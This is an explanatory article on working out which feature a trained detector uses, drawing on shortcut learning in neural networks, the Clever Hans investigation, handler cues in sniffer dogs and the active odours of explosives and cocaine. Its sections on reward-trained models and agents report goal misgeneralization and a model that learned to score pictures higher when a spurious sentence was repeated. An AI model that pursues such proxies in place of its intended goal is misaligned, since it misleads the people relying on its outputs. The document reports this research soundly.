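# Finding out which feature a trained detector responds to

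## What it means to ask which feature a detector uses

Dogs, pigeons and neural networks can all learn to respond one way to a particular thing and another way to everything else. A sniffer dog sits down beside a bag that holds explosive. An image classifier outputs the label "duck" for photographs of ducks. Any such animal or model is a detector, and its target is the thing its trainer wants it to respond to. During training, the dog gets food or a toy for sitting at the right bag, and the classifier gets a small numerical correction when its label is wrong. In both cases, the trainer doesn't specify which property of the input should govern the response.

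A feature is a property that a detector can respond to, and usually several features would earn the reward equally well. Photographs of ducks tend to contain water, so a detector trained on them could respond to the water instead of the duck. Practice explosives tend to come in small quantities, because large ones are dangerous to keep, so a detector could learn to respond only to small quantities. The horse Clever Hans, who seemed to do arithmetic, was responding to the people around him. A detector can therefore pass every test its trainer sets while responding to something the trainer never had in mind, and the error may appear only when circumstances change. Asking which feature a detector uses means asking what its response depends on, which even a perfect score doesn't show.

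### How a payoff strengthens whatever predicts it

A very simple learning rule is enough to show why the matter stays open. Take two features, T (the target) and P (something that accompanies it), with strengths t and p that both start at zero. On each trial the detector's expectation, V, is the sum of the strengths of whichever features are present. Then the payoff r arrives, and the strength of each feature present moves by a fraction of the surprise:

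change in t = a × (r − V)

change in p = b × (r − V)

The constants a and b represent how quickly each feature gains strength, which depends among other things on how noticeable it is. Suppose T and P always occur together, with a payoff of 1 when they appear and 0 when they do not. Learning stops when the surprise reaches zero, which happens when t + p = 1. How that total is split depends on the constants and the starting strengths. If both strengths start at zero, they end up in the ratio a : b, so a conspicuous accompanying feature gains most of the strength. If T already has a strength of 1 before P first appears, no surprise remains and P gains nothing, which psychologists call blocking.

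If r is a label instead of food, the same two lines describe a linear model that learns by gradient descent on its squared error. Deep networks are not linear, so the split is no longer a simple ratio, but the indeterminacy remains.

Experiments suggest that which feature a detector uses depends only partly on how well the feature predicts the payoff. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity from its availability, roughly how easily a network can pick it up, and varies the two independently. Deep nonlinear models relied more on the available features than the statistically optimal classifier would. *Multiple Feature Use in Pigeons' Category Discrimination* (Lea, Pothos and colleagues, 2018) reviews experiments in which pigeons did not always use the cues best correlated with reward. In studies from 1961 onwards where one stimulus dimension was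 enough for perfect discrimination, a single dimension controlled some birds' responses. Yet when Lea and colleagues trained pigeons on circles that differed in both hue and diameter, both dimensions controlled every bird's responses. They conclude that the relative salience of the differences matters. An investigator therefore cannot tell from the training set alone which feature a detector uses, and one animal's result may not hold for another.

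### Proxies

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, formalize the idea that a feature can be useful in training and useless afterwards. They split the input into a core part and a spurious part. In training, the spurious part and the outcome are dependent given the core part, which means the spurious part provides information about the outcome that the core part doesn't. In deployment, the spurious part and the outcome are independent given the core part.

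Their own example is a model that predicts which of two search algorithms will do better on an optimisation problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they find, not the size of the gaps between them, so stretching the scale of values while preserving their order cannot change which algorithm does better. But stretching does change many of the model's input measurements. A model with access to all the measurements reached an R² (a measure of predictive fit, where 1 is perfect) of 0.85 on ordinary test problems and 0.23 on stretched ones. A model restricted to measurements that stretching doesn't change scored 0.45 on both. Part of the 0.85 therefore came from information that the algorithms don't use.

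The definition leaves out an important case, however. If the target feature determines the outcome by itself, no companion feature can add information once the target is known, so none can qualify as spurious. Training can still favour the companion. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) gives a linear example in which a stable feature determines the label completely and a shortcut feature does not, yet ordinary training produces models that exploit the shortcut. The paper attributes this preference to the training procedure. Maximising the margin, the distance by which examples clear the decision boundary, leads to the shortcut, whereas models that give every example the same margin depend only on the stable feature.

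*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reviews other definitions of a shortcut, some based on causation and others on fragility, and gives a comparative one of its own. It defines one feature as a shortcut relative to another if the model wrongly relies on it, as shown by the model's performance on samples where the two features conflict. A looser definition is enough for finding out what a detector uses. A proxy feature is one that correlated with reward in training but is not the target. Features that varied together in training are confounded, and training performance cannot show which of them the detector uses.

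### Four rules with one training score

Suppose T and P are completely confounded, meaning that every training input contains both or neither, and the correct response is "yes" when both are present and "no" when neither is. A detector might have learned to respond to T, to P, to either one, or only to both together. All four rules score 100% in training. No other rule based on T and P does, because a perfect score fixes the response to two of the four combinations and leaves a yes-or-no choice for each of the other two. To tell the rules apart, an investigator needs probes, which are test inputs chosen to contain one feature without the other.

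| Rule learned | T only | P only | Both | Neither | Sufficient alone | Necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "T" | yes | no | yes | no | T | T |
| "P" | no | yes | yes | no | P | P |
| "Either" | yes | yes | yes | no | T; P | none |
| "Both" | no | no | yes | no | none | T and P |

A feature is sufficient if it produces the trained response when it appears without the others, and necessary if removing it eliminates the response. Under the rules "T" and "P", the sufficient feature is also the necessary one, which is perhaps why people readily treat the two ideas as the same.

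They differ in the lower half of the table. Suppose an investigator only deletes features, starting from an input that contains both. If the detector has learned "either", it still responds when T is removed, because P remains, and when P is removed, because T remains. Each feature looks dispensable, though the detector depends on nothing else. Now suppose an investigator presents features one at a time to a detector that has learned "both". It responds to neither T alone nor P alone, so both look irrelevant. This rule is the simplest kind of configural response, a response to a combination that none of its parts produces, and it is a real possibility with odours. With only two features, deletion and single presentation use the same two stimuli, and the mistake lies in how the investigator interprets the results. With three or more features, the stimuli also differ, because deletion leaves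 all but one feature in place and single presentation leaves just one.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, tested something close to this example on real networks. In their training images, colour, shape, size and orientation always changed together, so each predicted the label perfectly. In the test images they no longer did. If a network gave a small blue triangle the label that had gone with small things in training, it was using size, and if it gave the label for blue things, it was using colour. Across three kinds of network, close to 100% of test responses followed colour. Two of the three kinds scored at chance on every other cue, although those cues had been just as reliable in training. The order of the cues was much the same across ten runs from different random starting points.

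On a second set of images, photographs of faces, the networks leaned towards ethnicity over gender and age, but none of the three accounted for their perfect score on images of the training type. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks used a further cue that nobody had labelled. A table of probes covers only the features its author thought to include, and the four-rule example is solvable partly because its setup excludes any fifth candidate.

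Their images also differ from the table in that they never leave a cue out, because every object has some colour and some shape. A test image can only put the cues in conflict, which shows which cue prevails but not whether the other would have been enough alone. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) tests for both with objects and surface textures, using one test set where the two agree, one where they conflict, one with the texture suppressed and one with the object suppressed.

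A conflict test can also reveal an influence that a deletion test misses. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Of Chains and Gains*, studied models that look at a photograph, write out some reasoning and then score the picture's quality, so the score could depend on the photograph, the reasoning or both. For one model, before any reward training on this task, replacing the reasoning with filler of equal length slightly raised the rank correlation between its scores and human ratings, from 0.60 to 0.65. This deletion test suggested that the reasoning had no useful effect on the scores. But when the researchers inserted reasoning that the model had written about a different photograph, the correlation fell to 0.05, and the scores followed the quality of that other photograph. The model could base a score on either the picture or the text, much as under "either", and the text's influence showed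 only when the two disagreed.

Presenting features one at a time has misled people too. In *Attention in the pigeon*, Wilkie and Masson (1976) trained pigeons to peck for grain with a white triangle on red and a white circle on green, one of which signalled food. When tested without reward on each element separately, the pigeons pecked at the colour and hardly at all at the form. Retraining showed that they had learned about form as well, though the test alone suggested otherwise. The test measured only what controlled pecking at that moment, not everything the birds had learned.

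### Present, decodable, used

People who say that a detector "picks up on" a feature may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

The weakest claim is that the feature differs between the classes, which makes it only a candidate for the feature the detector uses. In the images of Scimeca and colleagues, shape perfectly predicted the class, but two kinds of network did not use it.

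A stronger claim is that an observer can decode the feature from the detector, for example by fitting a simple formula that recovers it from a network's internal activity. This shows that the activity contains information about the feature. Li and colleagues could decode picture quality from their models' activity at the end of the written reasoning, and more accurately after reward training than before. They then pushed the activity along the decoded direction, by up to one point on a five-point quality scale. The rank correlation between the models' scores and human ratings moved by at most 0.005, no more than after an equal push in an unrelated direction. Rank correlation is an insensitive measure here, since a push that raised every score equally would leave the ranking unchanged, and the experiment altered only one position in the text. Still, the result is a clear reason not to assume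 that a detector uses a feature just because the feature can be decoded from it.

Saying that a detector uses a feature is a causal claim. It means that changing the feature while holding everything else fixed changes the detector's response. Another experiment by Li and colleagues tested a claim of this kind. They added a neutral sentence to the instructions, either once or repeated eight times, and trained a model by reward. The long version accompanied the better pictures about 90% of the time. A control model saw the same pictures with the two versions shuffled. After training, switching from the short to the long version raised the first model's score for the same picture by 0.59 points on average, while the control's score barely moved. Because the picture stayed the same, the change in the instructions caused the difference.

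The same experiment shows that the result depends heavily on the choice of intervention. With the sentence deleted, the model's correlation with human ratings was 0.827 and the control's was 0.823, so anyone comparing the two would have concluded that the model was sound. With the pairing reversed, so that the long version accompanied the worse pictures, the model's correlation fell to 0.594, while the control's was 0.825. The model had learned to use both the quality of the pictures and the number of repetitions.

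### Where the evidence comes from

An investigator can examine the detector's past responses, its responses to new probes, and its internal activity. Past responses are the easiest to get, but most come from cases where the target and the proxy occurred together. The most useful are those from cases where only one was present.

Aviles-Rosa, McGuinness and Hall (2021), in *Case Study*, describe one such exception. Two certified explosives dogs sniffed an abandoned bag holding 13 kg of an ammonium nitrate mixture and gave no alert. The setting was unusual, the mixture may have differed from the training sample, and the quantity was hundreds of times the 30 g on which the dogs had practised. Any of these could have explained the failure. The agency then tested all seven of its dogs with bags in an open field. Every dog found the 30 g training sample, which counts against the setting as the cause.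 Only two alerted to the 13 kg, and both of those also alerted to a bag of newspaper. The dogs found 30 g of the confiscated mixture in 10 of 14 trials, so its composition explains little of the failure. After training on that small sample, only three of the seven alerted to the full 13 kg at the first attempt, no better than chance. Quantity is the best remaining explanation, although a test of seven dogs on a single day cannot rule out a smaller contribution from the mixture itself. Certification had established that the dogs could find explosive in practice amounts, but nobody had asked what else their response required.

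Researchers can read and alter all of a neural network's internal activity, which is practically impossible with a working dog. Reading the activity supports the claim that a feature is decodable. Altering it and watching the response supports the causal claim that the feature affects the response, so this procedure is a probe applied inside the detector instead of at its input.

### Classifiers and agents

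Classifiers learn from labels and make one decision at a time, whereas agents learn from reward and act over many steps. The same question applies to both because feedback on outcomes selects their behaviour, and any feature that predicts the outcome can come to drive that behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) explicitly compares goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal there, to a classifier's reliance on an unreliable feature. Both systems work under training conditions and fail outside them. One precondition the paper lists for goal misgeneralization is a proxy that correlates with the intended objective in training but diverges from it later. The paper adds that this precondition does not guarantee the failure, since the agent may still learn the intended objective.

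A classifier learns correlations from a dataset that someone else assembled, but an agent's actions help determine what it sees next, so an agent can create its own confounding. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding, where a policy is the learned rule an agent uses to choose actions. In their example, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the entrance to a maze and must walk to the goal of the same colour. It earns 1 for the right goal and loses 1 for the wrong one, with a small penalty for every step. While the agent still moves at random, it has to remember the signal, because its position is unrelated to which goal is correct. Once it has learned to go up after green and down after purple, it can forget the signal without losing any reward, because the path it is on shows which signal it saw.

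Suau and colleagues then put ice in the middle of the maze, so that agents slipped from one path to the other. Average returns dropped because agents displaced from their usual route could no longer choose the correct goal. *Breaking Habits* (2025) points out that earlier work on confounding in imitation learning dealt with spurious correlations that the agent had no part in forming. Here the agent's own habits produced the correlation. Checking the maze for confounded features before training would have shown no relation between position and correct goal, and watching the trained agent on its usual paths would have shown only correct choices.

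## Clever Hans and the cues given by handlers

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin whose owner, Wilhelm von Osten, spent four years teaching him like a schoolchild, rewarding right answers with bread and carrots. By the summer of 1904 Hans seemed able to add fractions, read German and name musical notes, answering by tapping a forefoot, moving his head or walking over to an object. He also answered strangers while von Osten was away, which made a rehearsed act seem unlikely. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911; first published in German in 1907) describes how Oskar Pfungst found out what the horse was responding to. Researchers later named a fault of image classifiers after the horse.

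During the lessons, von Osten knew each answer, watched the hoof and reacted when the count was right. The correct count and his reaction therefore occurred together, so either could have made the horse stop tapping.

### The commission that looked for tricks

In September 1904 thirteen men, among them a circus manager, a zoo director and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, examined Hans to find out whether the questioners were helping the horse intentionally. Critics had accused von Osten of fraud, and Stumpf described the group as a sort of court of honour. One member watched von Osten's head, another his eyes and others his hands, but nobody saw a signal.

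The commission reported that there were no tricks and that unintentional signs of the familiar kinds were also excluded. The second claim depended on the circus manager, Paul Busch. The commission assumed that he would have noticed a familiar sign, because it would look the same whether or not the questioner meant to give it. But the movements that mattered were too small for him to notice. Stumpf expected any involuntary signal to be a faint whisper through the nose, because he could not believe that a horse would see what a circus manager had missed.

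The commission also ran a test similar to the one that later settled the matter. A traveller named Schillings, who had learned to question Hans, gave the horse a number and left. Von Osten then came in, not knowing the number, and asked Hans to do a calculation with it. In five trials Hans nearly always tapped the original number instead of the result. Pfungst later suggested that some of the people present still had the number in mind, and that Hans was responding to one of them.

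### Questioners who did not know the answer

Pfungst worked with Stumpf and an assistant from October to the end of November 1904, mostly in a tent in von Osten's courtyard. He alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did, so fatigue or sulkiness in the horse could not explain the failures. For the reading test, he held up numerals that no person could see. For the addition test, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans heard both.

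| Task | Correct when the questioner knew | Correct when nobody knew |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping a numeral shown on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

In one apparent exception, Hans gave the correct weekday for 4 of 14 dates although the questioner did not know the answers. The horse's keeper, who was standing nearby, knew those four. Pfungst concluded that nobody present at such tests should know the answers.

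Hans evidently needed someone to know the answer, but a horse cannot perceive knowledge directly, so Pfungst still had to find the cue that conveyed it. He first worked out when the cue came. Hans did just as well when the questioner never spoke the question, and even when Pfungst chose a number only after the tapping had begun, so the cue must have reached Hans while he was tapping.

### Blinkers, distance and dusk

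Pfungst fitted Hans with blinkers 15 centimetres square to test whether the horse needed to see the questioner. Hans got 6% of 35 trials right when the questioner was out of view. He got 89% of 56 right when the questioner stepped forward into view with the blinkers still on, so discomfort from the blinkers does not explain the failures. He got 18% right in another 11 trials where Pfungst could not tell whether he had seen the questioner. A popular account, Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*, wrongly gives the 6% as Hans's success rate on questions whose answers von Osten did not know.

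A necessary feature can look unnecessary if the investigator has not fully removed it, as an earlier test with smaller blinkers shows. Hans strained to see round them, and in 39 of the 108 trials it was doubtful whether he could see his questioner. He got 72% of the doubtful trials right, compared with 24% of the 25 in which he clearly could not see. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as ones in which the horse saw nothing. By that count, Hans was right about 53% of the time without seeing his questioner, which would have made sight appear unnecessary.

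Hans became less accurate as the distance from his questioner increased, as one would expect if the cue was small and visible. In 70 trials, he responded accurately up to three and a half metres. Between four and four and a half metres only a third of his answers were right, and beyond that none were. Von Osten, who did most of the questioning, thought that the experimenters were testing the horse's hearing. Pfungst also remarks that the answers became less accurate towards evening, but he gives no figures. Failing light may not have been the whole cause, since tired questioners also produced more errors.

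### Making the movements on purpose

Pfungst found the signals by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, von Osten bent forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the expected number, von Osten's head jerked slightly upwards, and Hans drew back his foot.

Von Osten's head might have moved because the horse had stopped, rather than the other way round. To check which moved first, one observer timed the questioner's head with a stopwatch while another timed the hoof. When Schillings or Pfungst asked the questions, the head moved first in 74% to 100% of the trials in each series. The results for von Osten were much less convincing. The hoof moved first in all of the first eight trials in which Stumpf watched him. In the next 27, the head moved first in 48% and the hoof in 22%, with the rest tied. Pfungst blamed the early results on lack of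 practice, which is plausible but also favors his explanation, and these timings could not have settled the question alone.

Pfungst tested whether the questioner's movements controlled the tapping by making them deliberately. When he lowered his head slightly, keeping his body upright, Hans started tapping in 29 of 30 trials. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but did not move until 14, Hans tapped 14. Another two dozen trials of this kind gave the same result. The movements were therefore sufficient, at least for a questioner Hans was used to, and the words had no effect. Pfungst also showed that the forward bend was necessary, because Hans did not tap when he stood fully upright, whatever he said. The blinkers could not show this because they hid the whole person.

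Pfungst then varied the signal to find out which part mattered. Raising an arm, an elbow or a placard also stopped the tapping. Moving the head from side to side did not, and neither did putting a hand into the pocket that held the carrots, though one critic had been sure that this was the signal. Hans was apparently responding to upward movement at about the height of the questioner's head. Raised eyebrows seemed to work as well, but Pfungst could not be sure that his head had stayed still.

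Hans used other cues in other tasks. When von Osten told him to fetch a cloth of a particular colour, he walked in the direction that von Osten was facing. His mistakes show this, since in 73% of them he went to the cloth next to the right one, whatever its colour. Sound also mattered in this task, although it had played no part in the tapping. If von Osten called out as Hans reached for the wrong cloth, the horse moved on to the next. Hans fetched the right cloth in 37% of 103 trials without such calls, and in 54% when Pfungst included the trials in which calls had helped.

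### The same movements in the laboratory

Pfungst still had to explain how honest people could give a signal without knowing it. In the laboratory he played the horse's role, tapping with his hand while someone beside him concentrated on a number, and stopping when he thought he saw the signal. Of 25 people, including young children, all but two made the same kind of involuntary movement, and none worked out what he was watching for.

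The movement came from the release of tension. People grew tense as the count approached their number and relaxed when it arrived, and the head then shifted towards a less strained position. A bowed head jerked upwards, and a head tipped back usually jerked forwards. Hans's questioners bent forward to watch the hoof, so they all gave him the same upward signal.

Pfungst then attached levers to people's heads to record the movements on smoked paper. In forty recordings from four people, the jerk averaged one millimetre, with a range from 0.1 to 2.3. He estimated that von Osten's movements were at most a fifth of a millimetre, though he had no recording of them. Two of the four people knew roughly what he was looking for, but knowing made them worse subjects, which suggests that they weren't performing for the apparatus. Pfungst's success in reading one of them fell from 73% to 20% as the man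 became self-conscious.

This mechanism also explains the horse's mistakes. In a series where Schillings concentrated hard, Hans got 87% of 31 answers right, and every error was one tap too few, as if Schillings had relaxed too soon. In a series where Schillings was nervous and distracted, Hans got 40% of 40 answers right, and another 40% of his answers were one tap too many.

Pfungst thought that questioners had learned some of their signals from watching Hans, rather than making them naturally. Hans shook his head for both "no" and "zero", and his questioners unknowingly made a tiny version of the same movement. Pfungst reproduced the effect in people. One man's eyes moved left when he thought "left" and right when he thought "right". Pfungst raised an arm after each "left" and lowered it after each "right", and after seven trials the man's eyes were moving up and down without his noticing.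 A handler and a dog could presumably develop a private signal in the same way, and an observer who knew only the usual gestures would miss it.

### Handlers who expect a find

Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011), in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, tested whether a handler's expectations affect searches by working dogs. Eighteen handlers, each with a dog trained on drugs, explosives or both, completed two sets of four brief searches. There were no drugs or explosives to find, so every alert was false. In two of the four conditions, the researchers told handlers that a piece of paper marked the location of a scent. They used sausage and tennis balls as decoys to attract the dog in one of these conditions and in one of the other two.

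Over the 144 searches, the teams produced more than 200 alerts, according to UC Davis Health (2011), the medical centre of the researchers' university. Intagliata, in *Handlers' Beliefs Can Influence Bomb Dog Alerts*, reported that dogs gave more false alarms when their handlers believed there was something to find. Lit and colleagues state a narrower result in a passage that appears in Drug Policy Facts' *Drug Detection Dogs*. The total number of alerts did not differ between conditions, but their locations did, with more at the places marked by paper than at the places where the decoys had attracted the dogs. The paper markers seem to have changed where false alerts occurred but not how many there were.

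One objection is that the handlers themselves decided what counted as an alert. A dog might have sat down beside the paper because its handler slowed or stared there, as Hans stopped when a head moved. Or the handler, expecting a find, might have called an alert when the dog had done nothing unusual. Both explanations predict more alerts at the markers. In the university's announcement, Oberbauer emphasised how good dogs are at reading subtle cues, but the experiment did not isolate any such cue. NORML's *Drug Dogs More Likely To ‘False Report’ When Their Handlers Believe Contraband* (2011) quotes a more careful conclusion from the paper, which is that belief increased "handler identification" of alerts.

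The distinction matters a great deal to anyone asking what the dog has learned, though it makes little difference to the person whose car the police search, because officers act on the handler's call. Someone who did not know where the paper markers were could separate the explanations by scoring video that shows only the dogs. If the dogs were sitting at the markers, an experimenter would still need to vary the handler's movements, as Pfungst did.

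Another study of police dogs reached a different conclusion. According to a blog post, *is your k9 nose work dog working you* (2014), the dogs in that study found the target scents regardless of what their handlers believed, and the handlers' beliefs seemed to increase false alerts, but not by a statistically significant amount. The two results are compatible because a dog may reliably detect a real target and still follow its handler when no target is present. A non-significant increase also does not show that the effect is absent.

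### What blinding removes

In a double-blind test, neither the handler nor anyone else the dog can observe knows where the target is. Keeping only the handler ignorant isn't enough, as the episode with Hans's keeper shows. Someone must know the location so that the dog can get its reward, but that person must stay out of sight and hearing until the handler has announced a decision. Researchers have also used double-blind trials with cancer-detection dogs.

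A blinded handler can still guess where the target is. If every row of containers holds exactly one target, a handler who reaches the last container without an alert can infer that the target is there. A dog can also learn this pattern without cues from the handler. *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research* (Lazarowski, Krichbaum and colleagues, 2020) describes a tendency for dogs to give false alerts at the last position in a row. The remedies it reviews include arranging the containers in a circle, varying the number of targets, and including blank trials, which have no target and reward the dog for correctly finding nothing.

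Dogs may also favour positions where they have recently been rewarded. Randomising the target's position helps, but during training the target can by chance land repeatedly where a dog already prefers to look, which strengthens the habit. Lazarowski and colleagues report a suggestion that trainers first choose positions to correct each dog's bias and save full randomisation for the test. Using every position equally often makes any remaining bias easier to spot, because false alerts will cluster in particular places.

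None of these precautions removes a cue that moves with the sample. Suppose one person packs all the targets and another packs the harmless samples, or the targets come from a different cupboard. The dog could then learn the packer's scent or the smell of the cupboard, and it would still answer correctly when the samples were rearranged and its handler didn't know which was the target. The investigator has to prepare both kinds of sample in the same way, and can test for a leftover cue with containers that went through the target's whole preparation but have no target in them.

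## Explosives and drug dogs: testing the components of an odour

Once Pfungst noticed the visual cues Hans was using, he could imitate them and watch the horse respond. This is much harder with a sniffer dog, because people can barely smell the vapours it responds to, and a substance such as TNT or street cocaine gives off many of them at once. Investigators therefore use chemical analysis to identify the vapour's components, then present them one at a time to dogs trained to find the whole substance.

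### What is in the air above an explosive

The main ingredient of an explosive may be nearly absent from its smell. Dogs smell a substance's vapour, but commercial and military explosives barely evaporate. At ordinary temperatures, their vapour makes up between one in a million and one in a hundred trillion of the molecules in the air, according to *Behavioural and Genetic Evidence for C. elegans' Ability to Detect Volatile Chemicals*, a paper about roundworms as possible explosives detectors. Dogs can detect some compounds at about one molecule in ten trillion, but the least volatile explosives produce too little vapour to reach that level.

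Other chemicals in the same block of explosive evaporate much more readily. They include solvents left over from manufacture, breakdown products, and taggants, which manufacturers add to make an explosive easier to detect. Most are volatile organic compounds (VOCs), carbon-based chemicals that readily become vapour. Lazarowski and colleagues explain that researchers often use the term "active odour" for the chemicals in a substance that an animal responds to.

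To list the VOCs, an analyst seals a sample in a container and collects vapour from the headspace, the air above the sample, usually on a coated fibre. The analyst puts the fibre into an instrument for gas chromatography-mass spectrometry (GC-MS). A stream of gas carries the vapour through a long, thin column, where different compounds travel at different speeds, so they come out separately. The instrument breaks each compound into charged fragments, whose masses identify it.

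Harper, Almirall and colleagues (2005) analysed explosives from police stocks in this way in *Realizing the Science Behind Canine Detection of Explosives*. They were part of Kenneth Furton's group at Florida International University, which did much of the work on active odours. They found mainly 2,4-dinitrotoluene (2,4-DNT) and related compounds above cast explosives. Above plastic explosives, they commonly found 2-ethyl-1-hexanol, a chemical associated with plasticisers, and the taggant DMNB. Powder explosives had no chemical in common, so a dog that finds all of them cannot be relying on one shared VOC.

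The compounds on this list are only candidates, and the dog may not be responding to the most abundant one. Macias, Harper and Furton (2008), in *A Comparison of Real Versus Simulated Contraband VOCs*, point out that a nose may respond weakly to a compound that dominates the vapour. Their dogs ignored the dominant VOCs of marijuana, according to a later review by Poupko, Hearn and Rossano (2018), *Drug Contamination of U.S. Paper Currency and Forensic Relevance of Canine Alert*. Only one of 12 dogs alerted to acetic acid, the presumed active odour of heroin. Poupko and colleagues also describe research on people, in which the strength of a drug's smell did not follow the concentrations of its VOCs.

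### Three levers

A working dog can respond to a component by alerting or by moving on. If it moves on, the investigator doesn't know whether the dog failed to smell the component or smelled it and took it for something else.

In *Canine detection odor signatures for explosives*, Williams, Johnston and colleagues (1998) separated these possibilities by training dogs in a laboratory to press one lever for clean air, another for a target explosive and a third for any other odour. A machine diluted each vapour in stages, and the researchers checked its output by GC-MS. Once the dogs had learned the task, the researchers inserted probe trials with single components of the target. They did this for TNT, commercial dynamite and C-4, a plastic explosive whose main ingredient is the compound RDX.

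If a dog presses the clean-air lever for a component, it probably cannot smell that component at that concentration. If it presses the target lever, the component smells like the explosive to the dog. If it presses the lever for other odours, it can smell the component but does not recognise it as the explosive. Williams and colleagues believe that dogs can detect many of the compounds in a complex odour but use only a few of them to recognise the substance.

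The third lever leaves one ambiguity, because a component could contribute to the smell of C-4 without smelling like C-4 on its own, as with a detector that has learned "both". A dog would then correctly press the lever for other odours. To detect this contribution, the investigator also has to remove the component from the mixture or present it with others.

### Cocaine and methyl benzoate

Methyl benzoate is the best-known active odour. Cocaine produces it by reacting with moisture in the presence of an acid or a base, and it evaporates much more readily than the drug. Perfumes and snapdragons contain it too.

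Much of the evidence comes from a 2002 experiment by Furton's group, which Poupko and colleagues describe. Indoors, police drug dogs alerted to as little as one microgram of methyl benzoate but not to cocaine's other volatile by-products. Outdoors, 15 certified dogs were tested with banknotes and alerted in about half of the tests with one microgram of methyl benzoate and about 10% of those with 0.1 micrograms. The dogs showed no significant response to a gram of pharmaceutical cocaine indoors. Most also ignored that amount outdoors, though more of them alerted there to a gram of street cocaine.

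Pharmaceutical cocaine provides a rough deletion test because it contains the drug but much less methyl benzoate than street cocaine. Furton's group measured an average of 0.020% methyl benzoate by weight in four street samples and about 0.00069% in the pharmaceutical drug. But purification also removes other impurities, so the dogs' lack of response could be due to the absence of one of those. The test is therefore strong evidence that the dogs don't respond to cocaine itself, but weaker evidence that they respond to methyl benzoate.

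The weight of a component in a sample can be a poor guide to its concentration in the air that reaches the dog. A gram of pharmaceutical cocaine contains about seven micrograms of methyl benzoate, so dogs that respond to one microgram might be expected to respond to the cocaine. However, the solid released its methyl benzoate slowly, losing only 1.5% in a week and 13% in two. A drop of the pure liquid on a banknote would evaporate much faster.

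A 1997 laboratory experiment by several of the researchers who worked on the three levers gives a reason to doubt that dogs detect cocaine by methyl benzoate alone. They diluted the vapour of illicit cocaine until dogs could no longer detect it. At that limit, the vapour contained 0.02 to 0.04 parts per billion of methyl benzoate. When the dogs smelled methyl benzoate by itself, they needed 5 to 27 parts per billion, more than a hundred times as much. So at low concentrations, something else in the cocaine vapour must have helped, either alone or together with methyl benzoate. This is compatible with the Florida results, because enough methyl benzoate may produce an alert by itself even if dogs can also find cocaine when its vapour contains too little methyl benzoate for them to detect on its own.

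Training could also explain the alerts. Many certified drug dogs practise on pseudococaine, a product whose active ingredient is methyl benzoate. A dog rewarded for finding methyl benzoate will alert to it, so its alert is little evidence of what a dog would learn from cocaine. Poupko and colleagues suggest that dogs trained mainly on pseudococaine will find illicit cocaine by its methyl benzoate, while other dogs may use something else.

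Research on ecstasy shows how much a dog's training history can matter. Piperonal, a common starting material for MDMA, remains in some ecstasy pills. In a test of five dogs, three had trained with aids that contained piperonal. These dogs alerted 55 to 75% of the time when it was released at 10 nanograms a second, and nearly 100% of the time at 1,000. Neither of the other two alerted at 10 nanograms a second, and only one did at 100. Five dogs are too few to estimate the difference reliably, but pooling their results would have combined dogs with two different training histories.

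### TNT and 2,4-DNT

*Evaluation of odor compounds sensed by explosives-detecting canines*, Kitts's master's thesis from Purdue University, describes trials with 33 certified dogs and their handlers from eight government agencies. The dogs searched for 2,4-DNT, TNT flakes and a non-explosive training aid for TNT. They responded significantly more to 2,4-DNT than to the other two, and Kitts concluded that it was the main cause of alerts to TNT. Harper and colleagues also classed 2,4-DNT as an active odour of cast and powder explosives.

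Two groups got the same result, which is reasonably good evidence that 2,4-DNT is enough to make many dogs alert. The trials don't show that dogs ignore the rest of the vapour. DeGreeff (2021), in *The chemistry of odor and odor detection*, also gives 2,4-DNT as an example of an odour that dogs alert to in place of the parent compound, but maintains that dogs use the whole odour profile.

The odour a dog learns to recognise as TNT may depend on its training samples. Moser, Bizo and Brown (2019), in *Olfactory Generalization in Detector Dogs*, cite a study in which dogs trained on pure TNT failed to find real TNT of other origins and compositions. The odour those dogs had learned was apparently too weak or too altered in the real samples. It therefore makes sense to speak of a single active odour for TNT only among dogs with similar training.

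Kitts also found that 2,4-DNT sticks to the walls of its container. In quart cans, she recovered 137% more than the amount she had calculated would saturate the air inside. An investigator who puts a known quantity into a can therefore doesn't know how much of it the dog will smell.

### The dispute over C-4

Dogs that detect C-4 could plausibly be responding to cyclohexanone, a solvent from its manufacture; the taggant DMNB; or 2-ethyl-1-hexanol, which forms as the plasticiser breaks down. If one of these were enough to make the dogs respond, trainers could use it in place of the explosive.

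Harper and colleagues summarised field trials with local and state police dogs. They reported that 2-ethyl-1-hexanol was an active odour of plastic explosives and that dogs showed little or no interest in DMNB. Kranz, Kitts and colleagues disagreed about 2-ethyl-1-hexanol in *On the smell of Composition C-4* (2014). They found it in the vapour of PVC tile and pipe, electrical tape and credit cards, and the police dogs in their trials did not respond significantly to any of the proposed components.

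| Odour | Harper and colleagues | Kitts |
|---|---|---|
| 2-ethyl-1-hexanol | active | no notable response |
| DMNB | inactive | some response |
| Cyclohexanone | not classified | some response |
| Whole C-4 | the training target | strongest response |

Kitts concluded that dogs respond to C-4 as a mixture and not to any single component. Her thesis does not count as a replication of the paper by Kranz and colleagues, because she co-wrote that paper and both works very probably describe the same trials.

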